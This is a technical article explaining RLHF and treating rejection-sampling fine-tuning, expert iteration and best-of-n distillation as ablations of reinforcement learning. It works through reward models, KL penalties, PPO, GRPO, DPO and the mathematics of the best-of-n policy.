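# Best-of-n distillation and expert iteration as ablations of reinforcement learning from human feedback

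## What reinforcement learning from human feedback does, and what removing a part of it can show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they would pick, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model. OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3, a model trained to continue web text, into the instruction-following models that came before ChatGPT. Developers now use it as one of several stages in finishing a model.

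Simpler methods can use the same judgments. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a developer draws several answers from the model, keeps those that score best or pass a check, and trains the model to imitate them. Expert iteration repeats this in rounds, sampling from the model trained in the previous round. Best-of-n distillation is any training that aims to make one sample from the new model resemble the best of n samples from the old one. Its simplest form is RFT on the top answer to each prompt. All of these methods keep the scores and the model's own answers but drop the reinforcement-learning update, including its push away from bad answers. Comparing them with full reinforcement learning is therefore an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to find out how much it mattered.

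Practitioners have opinions about the outcome but fewer measurements of it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) observes that reinforcement learning keeps winning out over rejection sampling and other simpler methods, but concedes that the benefit is hard to quantify and that some of the reasons for it are not well known.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

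A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so for any prompt x the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over answers y. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a distribution a policy.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives the classic account of the pipeline. The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a fixed set of example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good behavior, and the SFT dataset had roughly 13,000 training prompts. The resulting model is the starting point for the later stages. It is also the reference model, π_ref, used to measure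 how far the policy has drifted during those stages.

Next, labelers ranked between 4 and 9 answers, mostly drawn from the SFT models, for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking K answers gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers gives 36. Any two labelers agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward model learns from these pairs to give any answer a single number, r(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

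$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs, where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l is the other. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0.

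Ouyang and colleagues measured how well reward models predict human preferences by training them on four groups of labelers and testing them on a fifth. The models picked the preferred answer 69.6% of the time for the fifth group, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. That accuracy is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with each other, but it leaves many errors for an optimizer to exploit. On tasks such as mathematics, a developer can often avoid this problem by using a verifiable reward, a score from a program that checks the final answer.

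### What the training maximizes

In the last stage the model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in InstructGPT, with no human labels attached. The aim is to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

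Here θ stands for the parameters of the model being trained. The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β is the penalty per nat. An answer that has become e (about 2.7) times as probable as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of β.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason concerns overoptimization, which means optimizing past the point where a higher reward-model score comes with worse answers by the true standard.

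Labelers in the InstructGPT study rated plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt, then the SFT model, and the model trained with reinforcement learning highest. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but that figure combines the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. Only the comparison with the SFT model bears on what reinforcement learning adds. Even that comparison doesn't fully isolate reinforcement learning, because Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose the SFT checkpoint, so the baseline had already benefited slightly from the reward model.

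### REINFORCE, the baseline and the advantage

An optimizer cannot differentiate through the act of sampling words, so it needs another route to the gradient of expected reward. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm, gets there with one identity: ∇π = π ∇log π. Leaving the KL term aside,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

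A computer can estimate the right-hand side. It draws an answer, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes the answer more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. SFT on that answer would move the parameters in the same direction, but without multiplying the step by the score.

Raw scores make a noisy multiplier. Suppose two sampled answers score 5 and 3. REINFORCE as written pushes both up, and if somebody adds 10 to every score, which changes nothing about which answer is better, it pushes both up much harder. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the sampled answer:

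$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

Subtracting the baseline b doesn't change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to one and so the expectation of ∇log π is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. It does change each sample's contribution to the update. With a baseline of 4, the two answers get multipliers of +1 and −1, so the update now lowers the probability of the weaker one. The difference r − b, called the advantage, estimates how much better an answer is than the policy's usual answer to that prompt. Samples with a negative advantage supply the negative gradient, which RFT and expert iteration lack.

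To bring the KL term back in, the standard approach replaces the reward with r − β log(π_θ/π_ref) and otherwise proceeds as before.

### PPO and GRPO

Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of answers for one update and throws it away. Generating text is expensive, so reusing a batch is tempting, but repeated steps on the same samples can wreck the policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes reuse safer. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

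$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.10 when the model generated it. If its advantage is positive, its gradient vanishes once the probability passes 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes once the probability falls below 0.08. Inside that band PPO behaves much like REINFORCE.

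PPO also adds a value model, typically a second network about as large as the policy, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The prediction serves as a learned baseline, so different tokens in one answer can have different advantages. The value model takes a good deal of memory, and it can also train badly.

Clipping can also be in the code but have no effect. At the first update on a batch, ρ equals 1 everywhere, so nothing is clipped. Lambert says one to four updates per batch is common, and a run with only one update per batch never clips.

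Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets rid of the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of G answers and compares their scores with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. With a right-or-wrong reward and 16 correct answers, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only 2 are correct, those two get about +5.6 each and the wrong ones −0.18. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and Lambert notes that researchers disagree about whether to keep this step. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong offers no comparison to learn from.

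GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. This difference matters less than it used to because, according to Lambert, many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards now turn the penalty off.

### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same objective by another road. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the KL-penalized problem, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is one. Turning that around expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

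$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The size of the step depends on a weight between 0 and 1, which is near 1 when the policy's implied rewards strongly favor the rejected answer and near 0 when they strongly favor the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and draws no new answers during training.

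### The parts that could cause the gain

*DeepSeekMath* writes the update for each of these methods as a weighted sum of ∇log π terms. The methods differ only in where the answers come from, what scores them, and the coefficient on each term. The coefficient is always 1 for SFT, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one for RFT, and the advantage for PPO. In the group with 16 correct answers out of 64, RFT gives the correct ones a weight of 1 and ignores the other 48, while GRPO gives those 48 negative weights, which push their probabilities down.

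Several differences between SFT and full reinforcement learning could then account for the gain:

- A judge's scores bring in information about quality that demonstrations lack.
- Training on the model's own samples, instead of text by other writers, means adjusting the probabilities of things the model already tends to produce.
- Refreshed samples come from the current policy. Old samples grow stale as the model changes.
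- Graded weights let an excellent answer count for more than a merely acceptable one.
- Negative gradients act directly on bad answers.
- The KL penalty restrains drift from the reference model.
- Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy.

The table shows which of these each method contains. It builds on the grouping in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which sorts methods by on-policy sampling, sample reuse and negative gradients.

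| Method | Judge | Own samples | Refreshed samples | Graded weights | Negative gradient | KL penalty | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | none | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| SFT on human-preferred answers | human choices | usually | no | no | no | no | no |
| DPO | human choices | usually | no | yes | yes | built into the loss | no |
| RFT | reward model or checker | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
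| Expert iteration | reward model or checker | yes | every round | no | no | no | no |
| PPO | reward model or checker | yes | every batch | yes | yes | usually | yes |

The third column has "usually" because preference pairs ideally come from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets that other models generated. The entries describe the basic form of each method. Some variants weight the kept answers or add a KL term to RFT.

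RFT and expert iteration differ in only one column of the table, so a comparison between them is fairly clean. *DeepSeekMath* reports a similar comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, between RFT on samples from the SFT model and a version that sampled from the current policy throughout. The two did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh samples pulled ahead later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. GRPO did better still, but it also used graded weights and negative gradients, added a KL penalty, and took its scores from a trained reward model instead of a correctness check, so its gain cannot be credited to the negative gradient alone. Expert iteration and PPO differ in just as many columns, and PPO also uses a value model.

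### Ablations and the share of the gain recovered

An ablation removes or disables part of a system, trains again under otherwise equal conditions, and measures the change in performance. Schulman and colleagues ran one on PPO. They trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. With a KL penalty instead of clipping, the best average was 0.74. With neither, the average fell to −0.39, below the random policy, because of a very low score on one task.

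The loss is 0.08 when a KL penalty replaces clipping, but 1.21 when nothing replaces it. Clipping and the KL penalty serve much the same function, so the contribution of either depends on whether the other is present.

The same kind of rescaling makes comparisons between RFT, expert iteration and full reinforcement learning easier to read. The share of the gain recovered is

$$S = \frac{\text{ablated} - \text{start}}{\text{full} - \text{start}},$$

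where "start" is the score of the model before feedback training, "full" the score after full reinforcement learning, and "ablated" the score after the reduced method. A share of 1 means that the reduced method did as well as the full one, and 0 means that it achieved nothing. Values outside that range are possible. A high share shows that most of the gain was available without the missing parts in that setting, which is weaker than showing that those parts do nothing.

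The ratio is unreliable when full reinforcement learning gained little. In an invented example, the starting model scores 40, the full method 60 and the ablated one 56, so the share is (56 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.8. If each score could be off by a point in either direction, the share is between 0.7 and 0.9, which is still informative. If the full method reached only 42 and the ablated one 41.6, the share would again be 0.8, but the same one-point errors could change it to −0.1 (measured scores of 41, 43 and 40.8) or 2 (40.8, 41.2 and 41.6). If the measured starting and full scores were equal, the share would be undefined.

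More generally, if the three scores have independent errors with standard deviation s, the standard error of the share is approximately

$$\frac{s}{\text{full} - \text{start}}\,\sqrt{1 + S^2 + (1-S)^2}.$$

With s = 1 and S = 0.8, this comes to 0.065 when the full gain is 20 points and 0.65 when it is 2. The approximation also becomes unreliable as the gain approaches the size of the errors. For small gains, it is better to report the raw scores with their uncertainty and omit the ratio.

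The share of PPO's gain that RFT recovers also depends on the starting point. Suppose a pretrained model scores 10, SFT raises the score to 40, and training the SFT model further raises it to 50 with RFT or 60 with PPO. Measured from the SFT model, RFT recovers 10 of PPO's 20 points, or half. Measured from the pretrained model, it recovers 40 of 50 points, or 80%, because both totals include the 30 points from SFT. The SFT model is therefore the right starting point for a question about reinforcement learning.

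The result of an ablation depends partly on how the models are evaluated. Ouyang and colleagues trained one version of their models with PPO alone and another that mixed in updates on the original pretraining text. Labelers' preferences between the two hardly changed. But PPO alone had made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks, and the pretraining updates reversed much of that decline. If labelers' preferences had been the only measure, those updates would have seemed nearly useless.

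## The best-of-n policy

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. It involves no training. The distribution of the answers it returns is called the best-of-n policy, and RFT on the top answer to each prompt trains a model to imitate it. What such training could achieve therefore depends on how good the best-of-n policy is and how it compares with the target policy of full reinforcement learning.

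### The probability of each answer

For a given prompt, let F(y) be the fraction of the reference model's samples that score lower than answer y. Suppose for now that scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Best-of-n returns y if one of the n draws is y and the other n−1 all score lower, which they do with probability F(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws could be the one that produces y, so

$$\pi_n(y|x) = n\, F(y)^{n-1}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x).$$

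With n = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes four times as probable, and a median answer becomes half as probable (4 × 0.5³). An answer at F = 0.63 keeps its original probability. With n = 16, the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less probable. The best-of-n policy thus makes bad answers much less likely, even though RFT never directly lowers the probability of any answer. Probabilities sum to one, so raising those of good answers lowers the rest.

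The formula uses only the order of the scores. Doubling or cubing every score leaves the policy unchanged.

A right-or-wrong score produces ties but makes the calculation simpler. If each sample is correct with probability p, best-of-n fails only when all n samples are wrong, so its success rate is 1 − (1−p)^n. A model that is right 20% of the time reaches 59% with n = 4 and 97% with n = 16. If best-of-n picks randomly among the correct samples, correct solutions keep their relative probabilities from the reference model, so clumsy and elegant ones become more likely by the same factor.

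### Distance from the reference model

To find the KL divergence, describe each answer by its rank u = F(y). Under the reference model u is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n it has density nu^(n−1). The divergence is the average log-ratio of the two densities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

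The last step holds because the remaining integral equals −1/n.

The win rate of best-of-n, meaning the chance that its answer outscores a fresh sample from the reference model, is n/(n+1). The comparison involves n+1 independent samples from the reference model, each equally likely to score highest. The fresh sample therefore scores highest with probability 1/(n+1), and best-of-n wins the rest of the time.

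| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 1024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Many papers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound, because a language model's answers are discrete. Number the answers in rising order of score, and let G_i be the probability that a sample scores no higher than answer i. Best-of-n returns answer i when all n samples score no higher than i but not all of them score lower, so

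$$\pi_n(y_i|x) = G_i^{\,n} - G_{i-1}^{\,n}.$$

An answer with probability 0.25 fills a quarter of the ranking. The integral above includes a shift of probability from the bottom of that quarter to the top, but both ends are the same answer, so this shift doesn't affect the model's output. Averaging over the quarter removes the shift and can only lower the divergence. For a model with two equally likely answers, the exact KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

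The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, because the same answer is then unlikely to be sampled twice. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but short factual ones often don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, they found the formula loose even at n of about 20. Published curves of reward against KL that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look worse than it is.

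### Three possible answers

Take a prompt with three possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 in rising order of score. Best-of-4 returns the weakest answer only if it comes up four times, which has probability 0.70⁴ = 0.240. All four samples fall among the lower two answers with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.815, which leaves 0.574 for the middle answer and 0.185 for the best. The exact KL is

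$$0.240 \log\frac{0.240}{0.70} + 0.574 \log\frac{0.574}{0.25} + 0.185 \log\frac{0.185}{0.05} \approx 0.46 \text{ nats},$$

against 0.64 by the formula. The win rate, with ties counting half, is 74% instead of 80%.

Most of the new probability goes to the middle answer. The best answer's probability grows by the largest factor, 3.7, but it started at 0.05, and best-of-4 cannot multiply any probability by more than four.

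### The optimum of the KL-penalized objective

Full reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a different target, the exponentially reweighted policy from which DPO also starts:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For a single prompt, the objective becomes

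$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the maximum is at π = π*. Any other policy falls short by β for each nat of divergence from π*. Sampling from π* directly is usually impossible because Z(x) is intractable, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) points out, but best-of-n needs only samples and scores.

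Both policies reweight the reference model in favor of high scores, best-of-n by F^(n−1) and the optimum by exp(r/β). The exponential weight depends on how large the scores are, so comparing the policies requires specific rewards. The table uses the same three answers as before, with β set in each case so that the optimum has the same KL as best-of-4, 0.46 nats. In the third row, each answer's reward is its win rate against the reference model (0.35, 0.825 and 0.975). In the fourth row, the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

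| Policy | Weakest answer | Middle answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.240 | 0.574 | 0.185 |
| Optimum, reward = win rate | 0.244 | 0.556 | 0.200 |
| Optimum, rewards 0, 1, 2 | 0.302 | 0.401 | 0.297 |

Best-of-4 is nearly optimal for winning comparisons. Its win rate is 73.88%, and the highest possible at the same KL divergence is 73.90%. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-4 differs considerably from the optimal policy but still achieves 92% of that policy's gain in average reward. If the best answer has a reward of 100 instead of 2, that figure falls below 50%. The optimal policy then gives the best answer a probability of about 0.36, while best-of-4's probabilities do not change.

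When answers are scored only as right or wrong, best-of-n on any single prompt is exactly the reinforcement-learning optimum for some β, because both policies multiply the probability of every correct answer by one factor and that of every wrong answer by another. That β varies with the prompt, whereas a reinforcement-learning run normally uses one β for all prompts. For best-of-4 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, β is 0.57 on a prompt the model answers correctly 20% of the time and 0.37 on one it answers correctly half the time.

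### When the two policies nearly coincide

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy with the highest win rate against the base model for any given KL divergence from it. This optimal policy weights each of the base model's answers by exp(cF), where c is a constant and F is the fraction of the base model's answers that score lower. Best-of-n weights them by F^(n−1) instead. For large n, almost all of the best-of-n policy lies near F = 1, where F^(n−1) is close to an exponential in F, so the two policies nearly agree. The largest gap in win rate at equal KL is at n = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy wins 67.6%. The proof assumes continuous scores, which Gui and colleagues defend by arguing that any single answer has a tiny probability.

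They argue that win rate is the natural goal for pairwise preference data, since preferences show which answer is better but not by how much. That argument is weaker under the Bradley-Terry model, where how often people choose one answer over another indicates how much better it is. PPO and GRPO maximize the reward model's score, so a result about win rates doesn't establish how best-of-n compares with their target.

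For continuous scores, setting nF^(n−1) equal to exp(r/β)/Z and taking logs shows that the two policies are identical when the reward is a constant plus β(n−1) log F. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, proved that this is the only such case when no two answers share a score. Scores with this distribution are densest just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further down. To test how much discreteness matters, they gave a model d equally likely answers with rewards of this form. The divergence between the policies shrank as 1/d², and by their formula, it is below 0.00002 nats for n = 10 and d = 100.

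There is no reason to expect real reward models to produce such scores. A more ordinary assumption is that scores under the reference model are normal, with standard deviation σ. The optimum then shifts their mean by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so its gain is σ√(2·KL). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier experiments had found gains growing with the square root of KL for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. At n = 16, the KL formula for best-of-n gives 1.84 nats, for which the optimal gain is 1.92σ. The expected maximum of 16 normal draws is 1.77σ above the mean, so best-of-n achieves 92% of the optimal gain. It achieves 91% at n = 4 and 94% at n = 1024.

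When scores follow a bell curve, reinforcement learning with a single β also gives four times the KL to a prompt whose scores vary twice as widely. Best-of-n gives both prompts the same KL, so a smaller share of its KL goes to the prompts where choosing well matters most.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result. It considers answers of m tokens and lets n grow as exp(mδ), where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token. Best-of-n diverges from the reference policy by at most log n nats, so it stays within the same KL limit as the optimal policy. As answers get longer, the mix of tokens in the best-of-n answer and its average reward per token both converge to those of the optimal policy. A policy that stays within the limit and nearly matches the optimal policy's reward must also be close to it in KL, so the KL divergence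 between best-of-n and the optimal policy, divided by m, goes to zero.

The proof relies on two strong assumptions, that the model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed these to allow models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that still adds up locally. The number of samples needed is also a problem, since at 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer requires e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Moreover, only the divergence per token vanishes. In the bell-curve case, the total divergence between best-of-n and the optimum grows from 0.29 nats at n = 16 to 0.68 at n = 1024, although it falls from 16% to 11% as a share of the distance from the reference model.

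In small numerical checks, Yang and colleagues found that the two policies were closer than their theorem guarantees. For every n up to 1,000, the divergence between them stayed below 0.01 nats for random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, and below 0.5 nats for those over fewer than 10.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on real language models. They drew 10,000 answers per prompt from the starting model and reweighted them by exp(r/β) to estimate the optimum's reward and KL without training. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n lay on or near the estimated limit at every n up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO fell well below it at every KL tested, even after an extensive search for good settings.

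This is good evidence that best-of-n is an efficient target for ordinary reward models, but it doesn't show that a model trained on best-of-n samples would beat PPO, because the tested version drew all n samples for every answer and had no training error. Success was also measured by the reward model's own score. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* stresses that the method depends critically on the quality of the reward model, and selecting strongly on a flawed model's score leads to overoptimization.

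### A one-in-a-million answer

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer by at most n. If the reference model gives an outstanding answer with probability one in a million, best-of-16 returns it about 16 times in a million, and best-of-1024 about once in a thousand. An even chance of returning it takes about 693,000 samples. These figures assume that the answer has the highest score, but they don't depend on how high that score is.

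The KL-penalized optimum has no such cap. If the other answers have roughly equal scores and the rare answer leads them by 13.7β, the optimum gives it a probability of 48%, at a KL of 5.93 nats, which is also what the formula gives for best-of-1024. Best-of-1024 has a much higher win rate, 99.9% against about 74%, because the optimum still returns an ordinary answer 52% of the time. But the optimum's average reward can be higher by any amount, depending on how good the rare answer is.

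If the rare answer is the only correct solution to a mathematics problem, best-of-1024 solves the problem 0.1% of the time and barely differs from the reference model, with an exact KL of 0.006 nats. Beirami and colleagues give a milder example with five answers. The best has probability 0.0001, and the other four are equally likely. Best-of-100 returns the second-best answer 99% of the time, and its KL is 1.41 nats, compared with 3.62 from the formula. The best answer begins to dominate only when n reaches about 10,000.

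The limit that Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated cannot reveal this kind of shortfall, because an answer with probability one in a million will almost always be missing from 10,000 samples and so add nothing to the estimated optimum. PPO and GRPO also learn only from answers that the model produces, so they may never find such an answer either, even though their objective would reward it.

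## Best-of-n distillation

Best-of-n sampling requires n generations and n scores every time a user asks a question. Distillation moves that computation into training. The model being trained, called the student, starts as a copy of the reference model. How close it gets to the best-of-n policy depends on the training loss, and several proposed losses bring back parts of reinforcement learning that plain RFT leaves out.

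### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, step by step

RFT needs a set of prompts and either a reward model or a checker. The simplest choice is to reuse the SFT prompts, although Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting.

The developer then samples n answers to each prompt. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more, commonly at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At 1 the model samples from its own next-token probabilities, lower values favor the likelier tokens, and at 0 every answer to a prompt is the same, so there is nothing to choose from. A temperature below 1 also makes the sampled answers more typical than the model's usual ones, so a student trained on them would have a sharper distribution than the model even if the developer picked answers at random.

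Next, the reward model scores every answer and the developer decides which to keep. Lambert illustrates two selection rules with five prompts and four answers each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | Best answer per prompt | Best five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
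| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Both rules keep five answers. Selecting across all prompts gives a slightly higher average score, 0.78 against 0.76, but it trains on two answers to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, where the model did worst. It also compares scores between prompts, which a Bradley-Terry reward model gives no basis for doing. Adding 0.3 to every score for prompt 5 would leave the reward model's predicted preferences unchanged, but prompt 5 would then supply two of the five answers and prompt 1 none.

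Only the per-prompt rule draws from the best-of-n policy on every prompt, so the rest of this section assumes it.

Finally, the developer runs ordinary SFT on the kept answers, starting from the checkpoint that generated them. Lambert notes that the settings for this step aren't clearly documented in public. He adds that some implementations mix in answers from other models. That may produce a better student, but it spoils the ablation because the student no longer learns only from its own samples.

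The code that accompanies Lambert's book pairs each RFT run with a control run on randomly selected answers. This control is worth copying in an ablation because training on the model's own samples can change its scores through sharpening or practice with the format, so only the margin over random selection can be attributed to the reward model's selection.

### The forward KL

SFT on the best answers has a precise target. The forward KL from the best-of-n policy π_n to the student π_θ is

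$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \| \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[\log \pi_n(y|x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on the student, so minimizing the divergence means maximizing the student's average log-probability on best-of-n answers, which is what SFT on those answers does. With unlimited data and a student that could represent any distribution, training would end at π_θ = π_n.

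Real data sets are finite, and RFT usually keeps one answer per prompt. The loss on that prompt is lowest when the student memorizes the kept answer, giving it a probability of 1. On a new prompt the student has no scores, so it must have learned from other prompts what winning answers have in common. This signal is faint, since at n = 16 the best-of-n policy differs from the reference model by at most 1.84 nats per answer, or less than 0.01 nats per token in a 200-token answer. Uncertainty about the next token is usually far greater, so most of the differences between kept answers are due to chance.

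Limited capacity causes a different kind of error. Suppose the best emails are either formal throughout or casual throughout. The best-of-n policy writes each kind 49% of the time, and each of the two mixtures (a formal greeting with a casual closing, or the reverse) 1% of the time. Suppose also that the student is too weak to make its closing depend on its greeting. The forward KL is then lowest when the student chooses each register half the time in both places, so it mixes registers in 50% of its emails instead of 2%. This happens because the forward KL penalizes a student heavily for missing answers the target often gives, and less for adding bad ones. The example is exaggerated, since real language models do condition on their earlier words, but a student can fail in the same way on any subtler property that it cannot represent.

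In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues analyzed the role of capacity mathematically, using bit-string generation as a test case. They compared SFT on good outputs with best-of-n sampling under a learned reward model. SFT works better if the student can represent the target exactly, because its convergence rate depends more favorably on response length. Otherwise, which method works better depends on how this assumption fails.

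In experiments the shortfall can be large. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and 5,000 review openings as prompts. They ran SFT on best-of-n answers for 16 values of n between 10 and 600. The students drifted too far from the reference model for the reward they gained. Best-of-n sampling had the best trade-off between reward and KL of all the methods in the study. A perfect copy would have matched it on both, so the students fell short because they imitated it imperfectly. This was a hard test for RFT, though, with a small model, few prompts and no n below 10.

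### The backward KL and variational best-of-n

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies gives the backward KL, which averages over the student's own answers instead of the best-of-n answers. For continuous scores, substituting π_n = nF^(n−1)π_ref gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_n) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log F(y)\big] - \log n.$$

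Dividing by −(n−1) turns this into the KL-penalized objective of full reinforcement learning, so minimizing the backward KL is reinforcement learning with log F in place of the usual reward and 1/(n−1) as β.

That reward depends only on an answer's rank. A median answer gets −0.69, an answer at the 99th percentile −0.01, and one at the 1st percentile −4.6. Moving from the median to the 99th percentile gains 0.68, while falling to the 1st loses 3.9, so the objective mostly discourages bad answers.

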